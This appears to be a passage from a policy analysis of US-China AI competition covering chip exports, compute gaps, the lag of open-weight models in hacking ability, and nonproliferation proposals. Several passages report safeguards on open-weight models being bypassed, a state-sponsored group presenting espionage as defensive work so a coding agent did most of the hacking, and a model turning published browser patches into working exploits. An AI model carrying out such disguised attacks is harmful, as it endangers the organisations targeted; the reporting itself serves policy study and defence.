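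Ball proposes that American model developers and chipmakers jointly build and operate data centers abroad, with government support. OpenAI already pursues such deals through its OpenAI for Countries program. AI Frontiers favors renting out chips located in the United States or closely allied countries, where the owner can see who the customers are and cut them off. Renting doesn't guarantee that customers will choose American models either, but it earns money continuously and keeps the chips under American control.

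A large market share is useful to a government in large part because of the ability to cut customers off, but using that ability, or even having it, gives customers a reason to go elsewhere. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic had to shut off its Fable 5 model for all users days after launching it, when someone found a way around its safeguards and export controls came into force. The episode convinced many foreign companies and governments that relying on a closed American model was risky, and made open-weight models more attractive because no one can take them back.

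This suggests that chip exports will spread American models only when the sale includes a model that customers would choose anyway, at a price they can afford and with access they can rely on. Most of the deals announced by late 2025 were for hardware alone, often with no public conditions.

Market share also doesn't show what a country can build. A country that rents all its AI from American companies could add as much to American sales as one that has bought enough American chips to train its own models, but only the second can develop a model that Washington doesn't control. China's chipmakers have almost no foreign customers, yet they supply a growing part of the world's second-largest AI industry. Likewise, if one supplier sold every nuclear reactor in the world, its sales figures still wouldn't show which of its customers could make a bomb.

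## Counting who can build or run dangerous AI

The closest AI equivalent to the number of nuclear states is a threshold count, the number of actors able to build or run AI above a stated level of danger. To produce one, an analyst has to choose a dangerous capability, set the test level at which a model counts as having it, and decide which actors to include. The test level has to stay fixed, because if it rose whenever the best models improved, the count would measure only how many actors were close to the leaders.

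### Choosing a capability and a level

Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous capability to test, because a tester can give a model vulnerable software and see whether it breaks in. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In the first, models attempt 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that call for a decade of security experience. In the second, they attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these attacks, on a corporate network of about 20 machines, involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

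Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on which reasonable threshold is used. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that it completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers also gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, but the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. K3 is therefore dangerous if the threshold is "has completed a network attack" but not if it is "can take over a browser engine".

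A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success. None of the models AISI priced cost more than about $85 per attempt. But the simulated networks have no defenders, and real defenders might notice the failed attempts.

Biological weapons are harder to test for, since nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a real one. Testers use questions and substitute tasks, and a good score doesn't show that an untrained person with the model would succeed in a laboratory. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading American models on biology and hacking tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology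 questions than American models. Kahn and Horowitz write in AI Frontiers that it is uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge to build such weapons. Until someone settles that, a count for biology can only cover models that answer worrying questions.

The choice of capability also determines which dangers the count ignores. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object that the debate about AI proliferation has focused on weapons of mass destruction and neglected surveillance and military targeting, for which armies already use AI. A count based on biological capabilities would leave out an army that used a commercial model to pick people to bomb.

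Governments have often avoided these choices by using training compute as a proxy for danger. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Diffusion Rule used the same figure for its control on model weights. In 2024, Khlaaf and her co-authors found that almost no existing model had crossed that threshold. They also pointed out that developers have matched large models with much less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for some capability by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A count of developers above 10²⁶ would miss those who reached the capability with less compute.

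### Builders and users

A cybersecurity index from Epoch AI makes a rough count possible. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list October 2026 scores for several models and warn that some are based on only a few tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 165. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171.

| Minimum score | Developers known to have reached it | Their countries | Open-weight model at that level |
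|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai | United States, China | GLM-5.3 |
| 165 | OpenAI, Anthropic | United States | None in October 2026 |

The developer counts are minimums because other companies may also have models above these levels. Lowering the level by eight points adds only one developer, but it means that anyone with enough chips can run such a model, rather than only users chosen by two American companies.

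When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone able to run the model can use it, whereas a state that builds a bomb adds only itself to the number of nuclear states. Companies in two states have built a model at the lower level, well below the nine states with nuclear weapons, but the number of actors able to run one has no clear upper limit. Neither count includes a country that has the chips and engineers to build such a model but has chosen not to, which would resemble a state with nuclear latency.

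Running a large model still takes some equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when each is stored in half a byte. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the parameters alone would take 18 of them. Few individuals own that many chips, but plenty of companies and universities do, and others can rent them. The equipment needed for a given level of performance also shrinks with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

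Users of closed models belong in the count too, since a developer can't always tell who they are. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organizations. The group had presented the work to the model as defensive security, and the model carried out an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on hacking.

The number of people who can use a closed model can also fall, as it did when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026. The Commerce Department had demanded a license for any foreign user, and Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Foreign customers didn't get the model back until 1 July. No government could cut off access to GLM-5.3 this way, because people have copies on their own computers.

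Safeguards might reduce the number of people who can use a model for harm, but they have done little for open-weight models so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on protected Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro barely interfered with its tests.

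### Why the count rises

Suppose a capability costs C₀ to build today, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C₀/rᵗ, and an actor with a budget of b can afford it after

t = ln(C₀/b) / ln(r)

years. If the capability costs $100 million and the cost falls threefold a year, an actor with $10 million has to wait about two years, and one with $1 million about four.

Meanwhile, the cost of building the best model keeps rising, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If it triples each year, the gap between the two costs widens quickly.

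| Year | Cost of the original capability | Cost of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |

A growing number of companies can afford to rebuild the model that was best three years ago, even as the number that can afford to build the current best model shrinks. Pilz and colleagues use the term "access effect" for the growth in the number of actors who can afford a given capability.

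The threefold rate is an illustration, but it isn't extreme. The cost of training the image classifier that Pilz and colleagues describe fell nearly fourfold each year between 2017 and 2021. There is less evidence on the cost of training a model to hack, but the cost of using one has fallen even faster in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost about $6. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, so they partly reflect how much profit each company wants.

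Publishing weights removes most of this wait. In the example, an actor with $10,000 would need more than eight years before it could afford to build the $100 million capability. If another company builds a similar model and publishes the weights after six months, the actor can start using it then.

### The open-weight lag in cybersecurity

How long open-weight models take to match closed ones therefore largely determines when the number of actors who can build or run dangerous AI jumps. In October 2026, Barry estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That is about twice the lag in general ability, where Raschka found in December that the best open-weight model trailed by 93 days.

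In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one released seven months earlier on the simulated networks. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks.

Open models appear further behind in the October figure than in the July one mainly because Epoch AI counts up to the date it published its estimate. Its six to seven months run from the spring of 2026 to October. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and GPT-5.5, the first closed model in Mantell and Stewart's list to score higher, came out in April. Measured from release to release, as AISI does, the lag was about four months.

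The lag has stayed fairly steady since, but the hacking ability available to everyone has risen sharply. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's latest open-weight model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model could complete the hardest network. Epoch AI had found Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, so K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, has probably reached the higher level in the table of developers. No open-weight model was at that level in October.

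AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced its new Kimi model's hacking ability before releasing it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Both companies evidently see a problem with publishing everything they can build. Even so, both models were at least close to the level that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview a few months earlier.

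### For and against a nonproliferation goal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for treating AI as a proliferation problem. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They would aim nonproliferation at terrorist groups and small pariah states, not China. They would rely on deterrence against other superpowers, with each side threatening to sabotage any project that might give the other AI dominance.

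Under the plan, governments would track advanced chips to stop smuggling to rogue actors. Developers would protect model weights from theft and build in safeguards that detect and block misuse, much as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. The argument is attractive mainly because every government has a reason to keep terrorists from getting such weapons. China would never help the United States stay ahead of it, but it might help keep a hacking or biology model away from criminals who could attack Chinese targets too.

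Open weights are the biggest difficulty for the plan. Tracking chips works best against a group that needs thousands of them to train a model, but a group that only wants to run a model can rent a few dozen. Security against theft doesn't help when the developer publishes the weights. The plan therefore depends on persuading the companies that publish the best open models, most of them Chinese, to withhold the dangerous ones. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might restrict future releases if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

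Kahn and Horowitz reject the nuclear model altogether. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so most countries lose little when nuclear technology is restricted, whereas AI is useful in nearly every industry. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Trained models are software, and anyone with a copy can make more. If open models are good enough for most criminal and military purposes, restricting the newest chips won't prevent those uses. They prefer standards and agreements for using AI safely, like those that govern medicines and civil aviation.

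Encryption is a precedent for their view. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s, but the methods spread through academic papers and free software. The US government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

AI's usefulness is a strong argument against keeping AI in general from anyone, but a weaker one against withholding particular abilities. A developer can sell a model that writes software and translates documents while refusing to let strangers use it to break into banks. Encryption is also an imperfect comparison, because a competent programmer could write encryption software cheaply, while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. For a time, then, a handful of developers decide how far a new ability spreads. Once one of them publishes the weights of a model with that ability, the comparison with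 encryption fits much better.

Any AI count is also less reliable than the nuclear one. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, and the nonproliferation treaty uses an explosion to define a nuclear-weapon state. No comparable event marks the arrival of a dangerous model, which a company can have for months before outsiders know. Inspectors might find a data center big enough for a major training run, but research that reduces the computing needed for such runs is much easier to hide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity for about half of the new methods behind two leading models. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

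The effects of a dangerous model can be just as hard to recognize. In early October 2026 Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights were released. A wave of critical software flaws was then discovered, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) admits he is nervous about his argument but largely stands by it, and expects attacks to speed up rather than jump to a new level. The flaws don't show whether he was wrong, because defenders use the same models to search for them, and a sudden rise in the number reported could mean that software is becoming safer.

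### What a delay is worth

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks using AI. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this as an admission that the agencies can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious actors. If that is right, governments can't usefully limit how many actors have the hacking abilities of today's open-weight models. They can still try to lengthen the time between the first model with a new ability and the first open-weight model with the same ability.

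AISI calls this period preparation time. It is a more practical measure than the threshold count because analysts can date its start and end, and governments can influence it. But the same number of months can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on what defenders do with them.

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the repair reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) took repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and gave them to GLM-5.3. The model used them to work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read files on a victim's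 computer if the victim had just visited a web page.

The delay would therefore have to be long enough to find the flaws, repair them and distribute the repairs. If that takes three months for a browser and a year for hospital equipment, a six-month delay protects the browser but leaves the hospitals exposed for another six months. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that removes the weakness from everyone at once. A delay there helps mainly if governments use it for measures such as screening DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks.

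Some proposals aim to stop the count from rising, not just slow its rise. Scher examines an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. The halt would restrict research as well as chips, because better methods would otherwise keep lowering the cost. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If costs fell a tenth as fast as before, the drop from $100 million to $3.7 million would take 30 years instead of three.

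Even that would only cause a delay, but the delay might last long enough for something else to remove the danger, as changes of government did in Argentina and Brazil before either had built a bomb. It would not affect models people have already downloaded.

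## Why the measures can point in opposite directions

When an American company sells a chip to China, it improves one measure of success by adding to American market share and worsens another by adding to Chinese computing power. The table gives the expected effect of five policies on four measures. "Firm" means the effect follows almost directly from how analysts calculate the measure, "likely" means some evidence supports it, and "uncertain" means it depends on how other governments and companies respond.

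| Policy | Compute gap | Capability lag | US market share | Threshold count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips to China | Narrows (firm at first, uncertain later) | Shortens (likely) | Rises for chips (firm), may fall for models (uncertain) | Rises sooner (uncertain) |
| Deny chips to China | Widens (firm at first, uncertain later) | Lengthens, after a delay (likely) | Falls for chips in China (firm) | Rises later (uncertain) |
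| Publish the weights of a leading US model | No direct effect (firm) | Shortens (likely) | Rises in downloads (likely), unclear in revenue | Rises at once if the model is above the level (firm) |
| Speed up US development | Widens if it takes more chips (likely) | Lengthens (likely) | Rises (uncertain) | Rises sooner (likely) |
| Slow down US development | Little change (uncertain) | Shortens (likely) | Falls (uncertain) | Rises later (uncertain) |

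No policy in the table improves all four measures. Denying chips to China means losing sales there, and speeding up American development puts dangerous abilities within reach of more people sooner.

### The H20 and H200 sales

The first row holds only if China buys the chips, which it has often declined to do. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay just within the Biden administration's export limits. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said that leaving the chip legal was an oversight. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. By September, Beijing was telling its big technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

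In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips by April, according to AI Frontiers. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

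In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that month that they could import a limited number of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese chips to run the models.

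The first deliveries came in August. Each company had an American license for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family there in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the shipments had stopped and the company planned no more. She gave no reason (AsiaOne 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

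Eleven days earlier, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s. Either the two anonymous sources for the stockpile number were wrong, or most of the chips came through other sellers or do not yet appear in Nvidia's revenue.

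The stockpile also shows that a sale can narrow the estimated compute gap before anyone uses the chips. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an estimate based on exports would count the 600,000 unused chips as China's. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so adding the stockpile to the 4.4 million H100-equivalents estimated earlier for China would lower the US-to-China compute ratio from 7.5 to 6.6.

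### Displacement

Suppose the United States would end the year with 100 units of AI computing power and China with 15, a ratio of 6.7. China bought ten of its units that year, all from Chinese chipmakers. If an American company sells China ten more units without reducing any other deliveries, China ends the year with 25 and the ratio falls to 4.0. If the sale leaves American customers with ten fewer units, the United States ends the year with 90 and the ratio falls to 3.6. Either way, the American share of China's purchases that year rises from zero to half.

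But some Chinese customers might buy the American chips instead of Chinese ones. Let d be the amount of Chinese computing power that each imported unit displaces. China then gains

10(1 − d)

units from the sale.

| d | China's total | US-to-China ratio | Ratio if US buyers go without | US share of China's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 67% |
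| 1 | 15 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 100% |

Market share rises whatever the value of d. The compute gap never widens in this table, even when every imported chip replaces a Chinese one. The sale would widen the gap only if d were greater than 1, or greater than 1.15 if American customers go without the exported chips.

Sriram Krishnan and Dario Amodei disagree on this point. Krishnan, the White House adviser who measures the race by market share, argued that Nvidia's sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its technical progress. If he only wants American companies to have a larger share, the value of d doesn't matter. If he also wants China to end up with less computing power, each imported chip must eventually reduce China's own production by more than one chip's worth. Amodei's objection, that American chips help China build better models, holds as long as d is below 1. His company repeated the point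 to the Senate in December 2025, when Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

A value above 1 is possible over several years, because a chipmaker that loses customers also loses money it could have used to expand. Suppose that without American sales, Chinese chipmakers deliver 10 units in the first year and double their output every year. With American sales of 10 units a year, they start at the same 10 but grow by only 50% a year. After three years, China has acquired a total of 70 units without American sales and 77.5 with them. After four years, it has 150 without them and 121 with them. Amodei would therefore be right if the totals were compared after three years, but Krishnan would be right a year later.

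Evidence from 2026 suggests that d is now close to zero. According to the AsiaOne report on the stockpile, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market in October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei could supply a good substitute. Beijing's import policy also keeps displacement low, since it admits American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves most inference for Chinese chips. So China gets nearly the full benefit of the few American chips it lets in, and Huawei keeps its customers.

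Beijing could hardly manage this as well with weaker American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are slow enough to export without a special license arrangement, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Cards like these may compete more directly with Chinese chips to run models, so their d could be higher. Selling China only chips that match what it already makes, as AI Frontiers proposes, would therefore narrow the compute gap less per chip than selling H200s.

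Whether American customers go without chips depends on how scarce chips are. McGuire said in the spring that every American AI company named computing power as its greatest need, and that AI chips were using so much of the world's memory production that phones, televisions and computers had become more expensive. Such a shortage makes the lower ratios in the table more realistic and weakens the argument that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to pay for research. The bank Jefferies forecast that November's remote-access rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data center revenue next year, but Kress said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect its total revenue (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

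### Whether denial speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls think the largest effect will come later, once Chinese chipmakers have grown by meeting the demand that Nvidia was not allowed to meet. The evidence for this is mostly opinion. *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) reports that analysts expect tighter controls to hurt Chinese AI companies in the short term but possibly speed up the development of Chinese chips. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies make the same argument more confidently. Rhodium's own scenarios don't test the argument because they vary American policy and Chinese chip output separately. They show what effect faster output would have, but not whether denying China chips would cause it.

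The H200 offer was a rough test of whether denial is the main thing driving China to develop its own chips. If it were, an offer of better American chips should have weakened the effort, but Beijing restricted the imports anyway. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on superior Nvidia hardware. This counts against the idea that Washington can slow China's chipmakers simply by selling China more American chips.

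It is weaker evidence about whether the controls started China's push for self-reliance in chips. Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, which showed Chinese buyers that they could lose an American supplier at any time. Earlier denials may have persuaded Beijing to protect its chipmakers even when Washington was willing to sell. If so, the controls sped up self-reliance, and reversing them would not undo that.

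Huawei's phone business is the best-documented case of recovery after being denied technology. In 2020 the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, on the legal basis that TSMC's factories used American technology. Huawei's phone business collapsed but later recovered. Mallaby, who visited the company in 2026, said its phones were still probably less powerful than those of four years earlier. Huawei compensates in other ways, such as improving users' photographs in the cloud. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Mallaby that a data center can similarly make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

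McGuire accepted the principle but doubted that Huawei could make enough chips to apply it. AI chips are much larger than phone chips, and more of them come out faulty. The phones show that a company cut off from foreign chips can develop replacement chips good enough for a product people still want, but not that it can catch up with the best chips or make chips in the quantities AI requires.

The number of chips China can make depends heavily on its access to chipmaking tools. Five companies, three of them American, one Dutch and one Japanese, make most of the advanced equipment for chip factories. Denying China foreign chips gives its own chipmakers more customers, but a lack of tools limits what they can make. Washington introduced controls on both chips and tools in October 2022, so their effects are hard to separate.

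Even if the export controls sped up Chinese chipmaking a lot, the effect could be hard to detect. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. When estimates differ by a factor of four, researchers can't reliably tell whether policy raised output by, say, a quarter. The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers more demand and political support, but because the chipmakers lack advanced tools, those advantages are likely to add more to output in the 2030s than before then. The table therefore lists the effect on the compute gap as firm at first and uncertain later.

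### How a longer lead can bring earlier spread

The same action can widen a country's AI lead and hasten the spread of dangerous AI. Suppose American laboratories would reach some dangerous ability in month 24, and a Chinese laboratory would publish an open-weight model with the same ability in month 28. The American laboratories then double their speed and get there in month 12. The Chinese laboratory speeds up too, but by less, and publishes its model in month 20. The American lead has grown from four months to eight, but the dangerous model is public eight months earlier.

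| | American model | Open-weight model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | Month 24 | Month 28 | 4 months |
| Double pace | Month 12 | Month 20 | 8 months |

The lead has doubled, so defenders have twice as long to prepare with the American model before attackers can download an equivalent. But everyone can download that equivalent eight months sooner than without the speedup. The lead would have to reach 16 months for the equivalent to become available no sooner than it would have otherwise.

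Distillation helps Chinese laboratories follow a faster leader. McGuire pointed out that its benefit grows as American models improve, so Chinese laboratories would also advance if AI began to improve itself quickly. He added that distillation replaces only part of the training process and doesn't supply the computing power needed to run the finished model. It can therefore shorten the capability lag without narrowing the compute gap.

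Slowing American development would delay the spread only if Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. If American laboratories took 36 months instead of 24 and the Chinese laboratory had to learn from their models, the open-weight model would arrive around month 40, a year later than before, and the lead would still be four months. If the Chinese laboratory could make the discovery alone, it might still publish in month 28, and the United States would have lost its lead without delaying the spread. How much Chinese laboratories rely on American models therefore affects what a pause would achieve, as well as how to explain the present lag.

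When an American company publishes the weights of its best model, others can use it without delay. This immediately shortens the capability lag and, if the model is dangerous enough to be included, raises the threshold count. Downloads of American models also rise. The compute gap stays the same because publishing a model doesn't change how many chips each country has.

McGuire argued that denying China chips helps against both problems. The best open-weight models come from China, he said, so anyone worried about open weights should first want to constrain Chinese AI. This is plausible, because a laboratory with fewer chips should take longer to develop each model it publishes. But a chip shortage could also give a laboratory a reason to publish. A company that can't serve millions of customers from its own data centers can still win users by letting them run the model on their own hardware.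 Denying China chips might then delay the most capable open models while making Chinese companies more determined to release the ones they have.

### Rivalry with China and cooperation against spread

Mallaby supported the chip controls when they began but had come to doubt them by the spring of 2026. He told McGuire that in 2022 the Biden administration faced the threat of China getting powerful AI and the threat of terrorists and rogue states getting it. He thought the administration had to choose which threat to address, and that by trying to keep chips from China, it gave up the chance of China's help in keeping dangerous AI from everyone else.

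He proposed a bargain like the one in the nuclear treaty, which promised civilian technology to states that gave up the bomb. The United States and China would agree not to allow powerful open-weight models, and would help supply AI to other countries that accepted the same condition. He argued that an American ban alone would be pointless because the rest of the world would use Chinese models. The two countries could enforce a ban together, because nearly everyone else depends on American chips and data centers, and only China has much hope of building an independent industry.

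He argued for closed models partly because a company can still act after it discovers misuse. When attackers used Claude and ChatGPT in a cyberattack in Mexico, he said, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off their access, which no company can do once people have downloaded a model.

McGuire, who had negotiated with Russia on nuclear arms before he worked on AI, said the administration had considered joint control and rejected it. He thought a world in which the United States and China managed AI together was "profoundly more risky" than one with a large American advantage. The administration believed it could get that advantage, and it did not expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith. By his account, Chinese officials see arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. He feared that the United States would hand over its technology and China would not keep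 its side of the deal, especially if China had moved ahead by then.

The two men also disagreed about how to interpret Chinese behavior. Mallaby had met academics and company leaders in China who were debating how to keep AI aligned with human intentions. He compared Washington's pessimism to its old view that China would never act on climate change. China has since built vast numbers of electric cars and solar panels. McGuire answered that China was still burning more coal each year. Conversations with researchers are limited evidence of what a government would accept, and so are an official's impressions of an adversary that the administration had decided to compete with.

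McGuire was open to some cooperation. During the Cold War, American engineers developed locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on this technology, despite their many other disagreements, because neither government wanted a thief or a rogue officer to launch a strike. He thought the same logic could apply to AI models that make biological weapons easy to build, since no government wants such models to circulate. He said such a deal would not require the United States to supply China with advanced chips.

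The history of the 1968 treaty supports him on that point. Washington and Moscow negotiated it while the United States and its allies were restricting exports of computers and machine tools to the Soviet Union through CoCom. The two superpowers were also competing in nuclear arms, and their arsenals kept growing for years afterward. They still agreed to try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other states. Coe and Vaynman's account of the treaty suggests that each superpower agreed partly to keep its influence over its allies.

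But the treaty required much less of the Soviet Union than Mallaby's bargain would require of China. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, and the treaty recognized it as a nuclear-weapon state on equal terms with the United States. China also has advanced AI, but American policy is to keep it from having AI as good as America's. China would also be giving up more, because its laboratories win users abroad by publishing their models' weights, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models. China would probably want something in return, most obviously chips.

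McGuire noted that China didn't join the nuclear treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. He meant this as a warning about how long cooperation can take, but it also shows that the nuclear regime could begin without China. A limit on open-weight AI would need China from the start, because Chinese laboratories publish most of the best models. Narrow agreements like those behind the cooperation on code locks look compatible with chip controls. An agreement to stop publishing powerful models looks much harder to reach while those controls are in force, although nobody can show that China would have accepted one without them.

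### A wider compute gap with a shorter capability lag

In the first half of 2026, the United States' share of the world's new computing power was larger than its share over the whole period since 2022. In roughly the same months, CAISI's estimate of China's lag in models fell from eight months to six. China fell behind in computing power while catching up in models, which is strange if chips determine how good models are.

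One explanation needs no loophole or error. Like a gap in model ability, a gap in computing power can grow as a ratio while it shrinks in months. Let R be the ratio between the two countries' effective computing power, meaning their chips multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, and let g be the factor by which both sides' effective computing power grows each year. The country behind reaches the leader's present level after

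t = ln(R) / ln(g)

years. If R is 6 and g is 4, the lag is about 15.5 months. If R rises to 10 while g rises to 20, the lag falls to about nine months. This works only if the follower shares in the acceleration, through distillation, published research or discoveries of its own. If only the American laboratories had sped up, the lag would have grown.

Supporters of the controls usually argue instead that chips take time to affect models. A company uses a chip for several years and may release a model many months after training begins. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's 2025 models, which the company probably trained in part on Nvidia chips it imported before Washington tightened the controls in 2023. On this view, the 2025 models reflected what China could buy in 2023, and the effect of later restrictions had yet to appear.

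A delay could explain why the lag hasn't grown yet, but it could explain why the lag shrank only if the compute gap had narrowed earlier. If the compute gap had widened steadily since 2022, models that reflected the gap of two years earlier would still have fallen further behind. The gap may have narrowed in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy modified Nvidia chips and Huawei was getting chip dies from TSMC through a proxy.

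Old chips are also a poor explanation for the Chinese models of 2026. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so chips installed by the end of 2023 made up only about 5% of the total by the middle of 2026. A Chinese laboratory with only those chips would have struggled to build Kimi K3. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to export to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, suggested the training may have happened in data centers outside China. Developers seldom disclose which chips they used, so the claim is hard to verify, but it fits what McGuire said in the spring, when a Chinese company could legally train an entire model on the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

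Chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad probably explain much of the contradiction. A count by location leaves these chips out of China's total, but the models trained on them still appear as Chinese progress. The measured compute gap can therefore widen while the computing power that Chinese laboratories use keeps pace.

McGuire said the controls become more punishing over time, because each leading model takes more chips than the last. But the shortage could grow for years before it affects the best Chinese models. Suppose, for example, that training a leading model takes 20,000 chips this year and that this number quadruples every year. Suppose also that the best-supplied Chinese laboratory has 100,000 chips and doubles its stock every year.

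| Year | Chips needed for a leading model | Chips the laboratory has |
|---|---|---|
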